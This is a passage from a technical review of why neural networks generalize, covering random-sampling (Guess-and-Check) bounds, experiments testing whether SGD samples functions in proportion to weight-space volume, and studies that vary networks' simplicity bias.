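For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, Berchenko estimates that targets with about 350,000 gates are learnable, using logarithms to base 10 and omitting the constants. Applying his proof to the same numbers, with a required accuracy of 90 per cent, gives about 12,000 gates. His result for deep networks needs much stronger conditions, including fewer examples than input dimensions and training inputs at right angles to one another.

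Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, study ordinary layered networks. They assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability, and that a narrower "teacher" network of the same depth produces all the correct labels. Their formula for the number of examples has 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no added constants computes the same function as a teacher with 10 hidden units whenever 10 of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can be anything, so only 784 × 10 + 1,000 = 8,840 of the 785,000 weights are fixed. With four possible values per weight, ln(1/p) is at most 12,255, and about 245,000 examples are enough for an error of 5 per cent. Counting all the weights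 instead would give about 22 million examples.

Doubling the hidden layer to 2,000 units raises ln(1/p) by only 11 per cent. Extra width raises it more in deeper networks, unless each unit has its own multiplier, so that a single zero switches the unit off. Many practical networks have such multipliers.

The assumption about the teacher is hard to check. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so nobody knows how large a perfect teacher would have to be. They therefore worked backwards from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs. For the formula to match the 30 per cent test error of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights of two bits each. They think such a network can compute complex functions but cannot confirm that a suitable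 one exists. Their analysis also covers teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Buzaglo and colleagues' result for continuous weights covers only networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that no training example lies too close to a boundary where the teacher's output, or one of its units, changes sign. With normally distributed inputs, the measured gap to these boundaries was close to the limit of numerical precision, and the result was no better than the one for weights restricted to a fixed set of values.

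None of these guarantees makes Guess-and-Check a practical way to train a network. By the 2018 estimate, random weights would fit the 10,000 MNIST labels about once in 10^620 draws. Pakman and colleagues call the method infeasible beyond very small training sets, and the largest they cite had 32 examples.

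## 2018 to 2026: whether gradient descent samples functions by volume

The Oxford group's explanation of generalization and its bounds on test error both assume that SGD finds each function that fits the training data about as often as the posterior predicts. One can think of a function's posterior probability as a volume, the share of all weight settings fitting the data that compute that function. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated the assumption in 2018, writing that SGD samples the region of zero training error "close to uniformly", and ran a first test of it.

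### Ten unseen answers

The experiment used the small network with seven yes/no inputs and one target function for it to learn, which had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 84. Each training set contained 118 of the target's 128 outputs. The other ten could take any value, so 2^10 = 1,024 functions fitted each training set perfectly.

They trained the network many times from fresh random weights and counted how often it ended at each function. They then estimated each function's posterior probability from the Gaussian process, averaged both numbers over a sample of training sets, and plotted one against the other.

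Plain SGD again failed to fit the training data, so the results cover the SGD variant that selects the worst-fitted examples more often and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The two probabilities agreed closely for both optimizers, with some scatter. The team called this promising evidence but said the question still needed much more work.

The agreement was close when σ_w and σ_b, which set the spread of the random weights and biases in the Gaussian process, were both 10. It was much weaker when both were 1, so the earlier doubt about which variance matches SGD applies here too.

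Averaging over training sets also guarantees some agreement. A function that differs from the target on one input fits a training set only if that input is among the ten left out, which happens for 7.8 per cent of random training sets. A function that differs on two inputs fits 0.55 per cent of them, and one that differs on three fits 0.035 per cent. The average probability of a function would therefore fall steeply with its distance from the target for any method that always fits its training data, even one that chose at random among the 1,024 functions that fit.

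### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, repeated the comparison on real data with a fixed training set, which removes the averaging problem. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. As with the 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs, they identified each function by its answers on a small set of images, here 100 from the test set. That still leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training set.

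To measure how often SGD finds each function, they trained the network a million times from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch (a full pass through the training set) that ended with every training image classified correctly. They recorded its answers on the 100 test images and counted how often each set of answers came up. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million functions from the corresponding Gaussian process.

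SGD's average test error was 1.88 per cent and the posterior's was 1.61 per cent. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in both, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is a small difference here, because any function that appears in a million draws is likely to be at least 10^24 times as probable as the average function that fits the training data.

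Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior probabilities of individual functions, including functions too improbable to appear in any sample. They created functions with 0 to 100 errors by flipping the labels of randomly chosen test images, and found that the logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly with the number of errors. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, so low-error functions can dominate the posterior only if they are, on average, about 10^25 times as probable as the rest. The team could only conjecture that the probability of SGD finding a function declines in the same way, because a function with 50 errors would never come up in a million runs.

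Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, which makes the close match less surprising. The probability of a whole pattern of errors is close to the product of the error rates on the individual images, so the two methods will give similar probabilities for the 913 functions if they give similar error rates on about a hundred images. Both are likely to misclassify a digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9.

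The posterior in this experiment also differs somewhat from the one Guess-and-Check would sample. The team trained with a squared-error loss, which pushes the network's outputs towards −1 or 1, and the matching Gaussian process also requires outputs near those values on the training images. Guess-and-Check only requires the right sign. A random network whose outputs on the training images all have the right sign but are close to zero would fit under Guess-and-Check but have almost no weight in this posterior.

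### Other networks, settings and labels

Mingard and colleagues found that SGD's results correlated strongly with the posterior for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and reasonably well for a network trained on film reviews. On a dataset of ionosphere measurements with 301 training examples, the trained networks had slightly lower error than the posterior (4.59 against 5.41 per cent). Four variants of SGD correlated well with the posterior on MNIST. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the agreement much tighter.

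Most of these tests used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for which the posterior has no exact formula. The team therefore used expectation propagation to estimate the posterior probabilities of the functions that training had found. This method cannot detect probable functions that training misses. The direct comparisons were also limited to at most 100 test images, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

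Training settings had a measurable effect that the posterior cannot explain, because the posterior does not depend on them. With Adam on MNIST, the average error was 1.13 per cent for batches of 32 images, 2.20 per cent for 128 and 2.67 per cent for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the step size) reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues respond that the original puzzle, why overparameterized networks generalize at all, is separate from the question of how to lower the error of a network that already generalizes. They argue that the posterior explains the first and that the optimizer matters for the second. The difference between errors of 1.13 and 2.67 per cent is small compared with the 50 per cent error from guessing, but for someone choosing a network to deploy, the lower error more than halves the number of mistakes.

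The match between SGD and the posterior broke down when the team replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The trained networks then averaged 13.4 per cent error on 50 test images, compared with 5.8 per cent for the posterior, so SGD did worse than random sampling. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks'. About three-quarters of the training runs therefore ended in functions absent from the posterior sample.

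All these comparisons use the Gaussian process in place of real random networks. Mingard and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which sampled networks of ordinary width and found larger differences from SGD than the infinite-width calculations suggest.

### Why a search might follow volume

SGD follows the slope of the loss from its starting point and, in these experiments, stops as soon as the training set fits. It never measures volume, but Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic reason why volume should still matter. They compare the region of weights that compute a function with the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD ends at that function. If one function's region is 10^20 times the size of another's, its basin is likely to be larger too. When the regions are similar in size, other features of the loss landscape can determine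 where SGD ends up. This is consistent with the result for random labels, where the posterior was much less concentrated on a few functions.

An older argument, from statistical physics, starts from the noise that the random choice of batches adds to the steps of SGD. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that if this noise had the same strength in all directions and at every point, SGD would behave like a particle jostled by heat. At the right temperature, such a particle eventually visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than others, so SGD does not converge exactly to the posterior. Mingard and colleagues add that settling may take prohibitively long, whereas they stopped training early.

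They prefer an analogy with evolution. Computer models of RNA suggest that an evolving population finds shapes roughly in proportion to the number of sequences that fold into them, because common shapes turn up first. The search doesn't need to reach equilibrium, since it ends with whatever it finds early.

The physical argument also led to experiments. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) compared SGD with two versions of gradient descent on the full training set, one without noise and one with added noise of equal strength in all directions. On a simple image task and a linear network, SGD ended in regions of larger volume than either alternative, and among solutions with equal training error, those in larger regions had lower test error.

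### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the Gaussian process by running Guess-and-Check on real networks in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022), which proposed the volume hypothesis. They found that networks from Guess-and-Check generalized much like SGD-trained networks with the same loss, and concluded that the optimizer has only a secondary effect.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to how Chiang and colleagues set up SGD. The task was to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 after training on 16 images. For each method and each way of drawing the weights, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that classified all 16 images correctly.

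| Starting weights | Guess-and-Check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| each weight drawn evenly from −1 to 1, as in Chiang and colleagues | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Kaiming, the standard method, which scales weights to the size of each layer | about the same | 96.3% |

Scaling the weights of a random ReLU network does not change its classifications. Doubling every weight in a layer doubles the output without changing its sign, so Guess-and-Check gets the same accuracy at either scale. SGD is sensitive to the scale because its steps depend on the loss. If the output for the correct digit exceeds the output for the wrong one by 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 and its slope is 0.27. If all the outputs are ten times larger, the loss and slope are both about 0.00005. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every image correctly, the slope is almost zero and SGD stops close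 to the boundary between the two classes. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving and ends with a wider margin.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess-and-Check had found, which already fitted the data. Almost all of them improved, ending up about as good as networks trained in the usual way. The functions SGD tends to find must therefore occupy only a small part of the region that fits the data.

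The architecture still contributes substantially. Functions chosen by coin toss would get about 50 per cent of the test images right, and random networks that fit 16 images got 82.8 per cent. The architecture therefore adds 33 percentage points of accuracy, and SGD adds another 13.5. But SGD reduces the error by a larger factor, 4.6 (from 17.2 to 3.7 per cent), compared with 2.9 for the architecture (from 50 to 17.2 per cent). SGD's effect can reasonably be called "secondary" in percentage points, but not in the factor by which it reduces error.

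The second dispute concerns how to compare networks by their loss. Scaling up the weights of any network that fits the data lowers its loss, so comparing raw losses is meaningless. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Peleg and Hein accept this for networks of the same shape but not for networks of different widths. They prefer to divide by the maximum rate at which the output can change as the image changes, because this gives a lower bound on how much the image must change before the network classifies it differently.

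The product of norms is only an upper limit on that rate, and a loose one for wide layers. For example, a layer that passes on 64 independent signals without stretching any of them has a steepness of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 8. Peleg and Hein instead used the steepest slope they measured at any training or test image, which falls short of the true maximum but is closer to it. As networks got wider, Guess-and-Check did better at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' loss but worse at a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's. Because the choice of formula could reverse the result, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on that choice.

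By that measure, widening the network helped SGD on both MNIST and CIFAR10 but made little difference to Guess-and-Check. Widening also didn't change the probability that a random network fits the training set. Adding layers made Guess-and-Check worse, while SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least when there is little data.

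Their largest training sets had 32 images. A function that guesses each label at random fits 32 yes/no labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries. They speculate that, with enough data, depth would help Guess-and-Check as it helps SGD, but they could not test this.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists often need to count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, even when those arrangements are too rare to find by chance. The logarithm of this count is called entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) applied the idea to a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. He found that badly overfitted solutions exist but have too little volume to be a likely result of training.

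Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the method to more tasks, including tests on a 40-point spiral dataset, house prices, polymer properties and MNIST digits. They estimated the volume of weights at each combination of training loss and test performance. Then, at low training loss, they compared the test performance with the most volume to the performance SGD reached.

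According to the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, the large-volume networks generally did better than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

This supports the claim that good solutions fill most of the space, but it counts against the claim that SGD samples by volume, because SGD's networks would then match the large-volume ones rather than fall behind them. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), from the same group, reports a more extreme case in grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training set and only much later begins to generalize. The paper compares this to a liquid that cools so fast that it sets as glass instead of forming crystals. On this account, gradient-based training settles too quickly among solutions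 that do not generalize, although generalizing solutions have much more volume. An experimental optimizer based on the volume estimates removed the delay.

### The Wang-Landau experiments

By 2025 the measurements conflicted. SGD clearly beat random sampling in Peleg and Hein's tests, but random sampling matched or beat SGD in tests by Yang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict, and set out to measure volumes for training sets too large for Guess-and-Check.

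One study used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. Let g(A,Q) be the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. The base model has 75,958 weights, so g summed over all A and Q is 2^75,958. If A is the whole training set, a setting sampled at random from those that get every training image right would probably get close to Q test images right, where Q is the value with the largest g(A,Q).

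The Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001, estimates g without visiting more than a tiny fraction of the settings. It starts with the guess that g is the same everywhere and takes a random walk through the weights. Each step goes as follows:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually between three and nine).
2. Count how many training and test images the new network gets right, which gives a new pair (A′,Q′).
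3. Move to the new network with probability g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.

Suppose networks with 75 per cent test accuracy are a million times as common as networks with 80 per cent. An ordinary random walk would spend about a millionth of its time among the more accurate networks. If the estimates of g are right, the third step always accepts a move from 75 to 80 per cent but accepts only one in a million attempted moves back, so the walk spends equal time at both. If the estimate for some pair is too low, the walk spends too long there, and the fourth step raises the estimate until the visits even out.

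The factor f starts at e, about 2.72. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm resets the visit counts and replaces f with its square root, which makes later corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 such reductions, by which point each visit changed the estimate by less than a thousandth of a per cent. To save time, they split the range of accuracies into overlapping pieces, gave each its own walk, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. The longest computation still took 645 hours, and each of its walks made almost a billion steps.

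They also had to limit the estimates to networks with at most five mistakes on the training set, and to a band of test accuracies ten percentage points wide around the peak found in trial runs. The estimates would have missed a second peak far from that band.

For comparison, they trained the same networks by gradient descent on the whole training set and by SGD on small batches, in both cases with Adam and a method adapted to two-valued weights. The table gives the base model's test accuracy on all ten classes.

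| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical network that fits the data gets closer to the trained one as data accumulate. With more data, the counts also became more sharply peaked, so nearly all fitting networks had almost the same test accuracy. Both trends agree with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD matched the posterior more closely as the training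 set grew.

A gap remains in every case, however, and the evidence that it keeps closing is mixed. The experiments covered 12 combinations of three networks, two datasets and two training methods. The gap shrank in all 12 from 30 to 300 images, but from 300 to 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also exaggerates how much it narrows, because two accuracies that both rise towards 100 per cent must converge. On MNIST, the base model's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times with 600. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the gap narrowed on both measures.

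The amount of data also cannot be the whole reason for the earlier disagreement. Pakman and colleagues place the experiments of Yang and colleagues in the large-sample regime, but the MNIST test in the 2025 preprint used only 250 training images. At 300 images, Pakman and colleagues still found random sampling 12 to 17 points behind on MNIST with the base model. Network size is a more plausible explanation. The MNIST network in the preprint had 362 weights, about 1.4 per image, while the base model had more than 250 per image at 300 images. This would fit with the finding that the advantage of large-volume networks is greatest when networks are narrow, though nobody has yet varied network size and the amount of data separately.

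In 16 of the 18 settings, full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD. Gradient training's lead here must therefore come from following the gradient, not from the random choice of batches that the statistical-physics argument relies on.

Pakman and colleagues stress that their small networks with two-valued weights differ from those commonly used. They chose this setup because its volumes can be counted, and they leave networks with continuous weights to future work.

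They also question how much the volume hypothesis explains. Whether a weight setting generalizes well depends on the correct answers outside the training set, so good solutions can fill most of the space for one task but not for another with the same training data. They regard the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which concerns the network alone, and as tautological or ill-defined when treated as the basic explanation.

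### Width and depth

The studies disagree about how a network's width and depth affect random sampling. Peleg and Hein found that extra width made little difference and extra depth made results worse. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks usually did slightly better, by about two percentage points on MNIST, and that depth had mixed effects, and they attributed the discrepancy to the particular networks and datasets used.

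Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simpler model than Peleg and Hein's. The "network" is a product of matrices, and the task is typically to recover a large table of numbers from partial information about it. They proved that Guess-and-Check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of matrices (the depth) grows. The result on depth is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's. The result on width is, to their knowledge, the first proof that Guess-and-Check is inferior to gradient descent in any setting.

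A rough argument makes both results plausible. Each entry in the product of two random matrices of width k is a sum of k random terms. For large k, the entries behave like independent random draws, so matching the known entries gives no information about the missing ones. When many random matrices are multiplied, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, until one direction dominates. Every row of the product is then close to a multiple of a single row, so a few known entries are enough to fill in the rest.

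The same calculation gives a different result for ordinary networks, because they receive inputs, and an infinitely wide network still gives correlated outputs for similar images. Great width therefore need not ruin random sampling in these networks. The proof rules out a general theorem that volume alone is always enough, but it doesn't settle whether volume is enough for networks that classify images.

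### The volume around one trained network

The experiments above measured the volume of whole classes of functions in small networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the local volume around a single trained network, meaning the volume of nearby weight settings that behave much like it. They pick directions from the trained weights and measure how far the weights can move in each before the network's behavior changes too much.

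In many dimensions, a few directions account for almost all the volume. With 1,000 weights, volume grows with the 1,000th power of distance, so a direction in which one can go 1 per cent further counts about 21,000 times as much. Randomly chosen directions usually miss the ones that matter most, which makes the estimate too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use importance sampling, which picks promising directions more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. They claim only that the resulting estimates seem to rise and fall with the true volume, not that they are accurate.

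The estimated volume shrank during training, and it was smaller for networks that overfitted or were deliberately "poisoned" to generalize badly than for networks that generalized. The paper describes these results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, with more research needed to confirm or refute any specific version of it.

Their version also differs from the one that Guess-and-Check tests. Pakman and colleagues ask whether most of the weights that fit the training data also do well on the test data. A local volume measures only the region around one solution. Poor solutions may each have a small local volume but be so numerous that their combined volume exceeds that of the good ones.

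The size of the region around a solution also does not give the probability that SGD reaches it. Estimating that probability would require measuring the region around the starting point, which means finding how far the initial weights can move before training leads to different behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as a next step and think their earlier method, which tracks how small changes in the initial weights affect the final ones, might make it possible.

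## 2023 to 2026: changing the strength of the bias

The Oxford group's early experiments all used networks with about the same bias towards simple functions, because changing the spread of a ReLU network's random weights does not change its bias. Those networks generalized well, but another property they shared could have been the reason. Showing that the bias matters requires weakening it and checking whether generalization gets worse.

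In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the strength of the bias by using tanh units instead of ReLU. *Nature Communications* published the revised paper in January 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

### Order and chaos

The group had found in 2019 that large random weights make a tanh network's responses to different inputs less alike at each layer. Most of the weighted sums fall on the flat ends of the tanh curve, so a small change in the input can flip a unit's output between about −1 and 1. In a deep network, small differences grow until the responses have little in common (the chaotic regime). Small weights make the responses more alike at each layer (the ordered regime).

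The spread of the random weights, σ_w, determines whether a tanh network is ordered or chaotic. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely wide layers, an ordered network gives the same output for every input. In a chaotic network, the correlation between outputs for different inputs settles at a fixed value, which falls to zero as σ_w grows. At zero correlation, the outputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The simplicity bias then disappears, because all 2^128 functions of seven yes/no inputs are equally likely.

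The 2018 bound holds in both regimes, because it limits the probability of complex outputs without requiring a map to be biased.

The main test used a network with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, which can represent every function of those inputs. Mingard and colleagues drew its weights 10^8 times for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the prior became less biased as σ_w increased.

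They then used the SGD variant from 2018 to train the networks on 64 of a target function's 128 outputs until the networks fitted all 64, and measured the error on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training set.

The unbiased learner did no better than guessing. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 network had a much lower error than the σ_w = 8 network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on the most complex ones. No-free-lunch theorems guarantee that the three learners do equally badly when averaged over all targets. The function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target at σ_w = 1 and more complex than the target at σ_w = 8.

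### Counting functions against probabilities

The σ_w = 8 network is still strongly biased toward simple functions. The paper estimates that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Counting the functions at each level of complexity shows why this bias is not enough.

Let P(K) be the total probability of all functions with complexity K. By the counting argument, there are about 2^K such functions. If every function is equally likely, half of the probability is at the highest complexity, a quarter is one bit below it, and so on. If each function instead has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and P(K) is the same at every complexity.

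The Zipf's law from 2018 implies the same, because it gives each of the 128 doublings of rank an equal share of the probability.

If the bias is slightly weaker, so that probability is proportional to 2^(−αK) with α below 1, P(K) grows as 2^((1−α)K). The table shows the effect for an idealized network with 2^K functions at each level from 1 to 128 bits.

| α | How many times likelier a 1-bit function is than a 128-bit one | Chance that a random network's function has 64 bits or fewer |
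|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^38 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10^34 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 10^19 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 0 | 1 | about 1 in 2 × 10^19 |

At α = 0.9, the simplest functions are still favoured by 34 orders of magnitude, but almost 99 per cent of random networks compute a function in the upper half of the complexity range.

The same reasoning applies to the σ_w = 8 network. The average function has a probability of 2^(−128), so a function 10^25 times as probable has a probability of about 2^(−45). Fewer than 2^41 functions have a complexity of 40 bits or less. Even if each were as probable as the simplest, their combined probability would be less than 1/16. Random weights almost always give a complex function, and SGD did not overcome this.

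In the experiments, P(K) was nearly flat for the σ_w = 1 network and rose steeply with complexity for σ_w = 8. The 2025 abstract makes the stronger claim that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The measurement is too coarse to establish this because it uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which only roughly approximates K for 128-bit strings.

A bias can also be too strong. With α = 1.1, half of the probability would be on the ten simplest levels, and the network would struggle to find complex functions even when they were needed to fit the data. Mingard and colleagues could not make a network's bias much stronger than it already was, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

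### Capping complexity and predicting the outcome

Mingard and colleagues also separated the bias from other properties by limiting complexity directly. In a test with 100 training examples, they discarded every solution with a complexity above a limit K_M. When K_M was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when K_M equalled the target's complexity.

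Above that point, the unbiased learner's error rose linearly with K_M, as the textbook bound on error predicts. Fewer than 2^(K_M+1) functions fall under the limit, so the bound is (ln 2^(K_M+1) + ln(1/δ))/m, where m is the number of examples. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 24 per cent at K_M = 30 and 45 per cent at K_M = 60. The σ_w = 1 network's error hardly changed, because its prior already gives the many complex functions so little weight that allowing them makes little difference.

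Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior. At each level of complexity, they took the five most accurate functions they could find, using a search that included all of the roughly 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five inputs. A function with error ε fits m random training examples with probability (1−ε)^m. They averaged this probability over the five functions and multiplied the average by P(K).

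The fit probabilities depend only on the target and the number of examples, so any difference between the predictions for the two networks comes from P(K). The predicted distributions of complexity closely matched the SGD results for three targets and several training set sizes. Averaging over one or 50 functions instead of five made little difference.

This result helps to rule out the explanation that σ_w affects the learned function through SGD rather than through the prior. Changing σ_w also changes the weights from which SGD starts, and Peleg and Hein had shown that the scale of those weights affects where SGD ends up. The prediction uses no information about SGD, yet it reproduces the difference between the two networks. An exact Gaussian-process calculation for a similar task with squared-error loss also matched SGD closely. However, the method requires knowing the target function,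 so it can explain results but not forecast them on real data. It also predicts only the complexity of the learned function, and many functions have the same complexity.

For images, the group trained fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into chaos. Random networks with a larger σ_w also computed more complex functions, as measured by the critical sample ratio. When the group randomized 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more biased networks shrank. This pattern matches the seven-input results, but the group could not calculate the fit probabilities for images, so the explanation for images relies on that similarity.

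### Which parts of a network set the bias

The group's tanh networks show that the bias depends on design choices. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined those choices one at a time. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the average frequency of the waves that make it up, the average degree of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

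| Component | Complexity of the functions that random weights give |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | low at any depth and any size of weights |
| Smoother relatives of ReLU (GELU, Swish, SELU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| tanh, Gaussian and sine units | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Width of the layers | no effect |
| Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size | removes the effect of weight size |
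| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | close to the lowest level for all units, at any depth |
| Multiplying signals by one another, as attention layers do | rises, even with ReLU units |

They concluded that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. Each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which is low for the components researchers use most. They suggested that researchers settled on these components because they work well on real data, which tend to have simple patterns.

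To show that the bias can be absent, they built a network that adds up sine waves with fixed frequencies and random strengths. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice because it is not biased toward any of the functions that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues had found that randomly drawn networks generalize well if they fit the data, but this did not hold for this architecture. Whether most networks that fit the data generalize well therefore depends on the architecture.

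They then tested whether a preference for complexity can help. The network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to answer yes if their sum, modulo M, was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the correct answer alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalized only for M = 10. Networks with some other kinds of unit could solve all three versions if the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by the right constant, and the best constant was larger for smaller M. Some kinds of unit failed whatever the constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough.

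Teney and colleagues also started a simplicity-biased network from a complex function, and gradient descent still did not end at complex functions. The preference for simple functions therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from the simplicity of the initial function.

They also had GPT-2, a transformer language model, generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens with random, untrained weights. The sequences were fairly simple. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made them simpler, and tanh or sine units made them more complex. This suggests that the results carry over to transformers, though Teney and colleagues mostly studied small networks and offer simulations rather than proofs.

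Later studies changed the bias of larger, pretrained models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) modified CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They smoothed the ReLU units in some versions and rescaled the layer normalization in others. To measure the bias, they divided a model's sensitivity to coarse changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. With the smoothest units, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 in one model, while an earlier measure based on overall sensitivity barely changed. In a larger model, the ratio fluctuated before it rose.

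The best strength of the bias depended on the task. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on images that differ from the training data. They were also more resistant to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, if the attacker had designed the changes using another model. A weaker bias was better when the attacker had used the model itself. These results measure complexity as sensitivity to fine detail, which is only loosely related to the length of a function's shortest description.

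Mingard and colleagues could not strengthen the bias through the random weights, but another approach is to add a complexity penalty to the training loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blended pairs of inputs in varying proportions and fitted polynomials to the network's output as the proportions changed. Their complexity measure, the "effective degree", is high when the fit needs large high-degree terms. Across 27 training settings for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Penalizing it improved generalization in image and text classification, in fine-tuning CLIP and in reinforcement learning. Standard tasks therefore seem to benefit from a somewhat stronger preference for simplicity than ordinary training provides.

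### When the simple function is the wrong one

All of this assumes that the right function is simple. In many datasets, several features predict the label, and the simplest one may do so only by coincidence in the training set. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for almost every picture but fails on polar bears, while shape is harder to learn but almost always works.

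One study built datasets in which the simplicity of each feature was known exactly. In one dataset, every picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR10 photograph. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. Four standard image networks reached 100 per cent accuracy by relying entirely on the digit. Shuffling the digits between pictures reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. One of these networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

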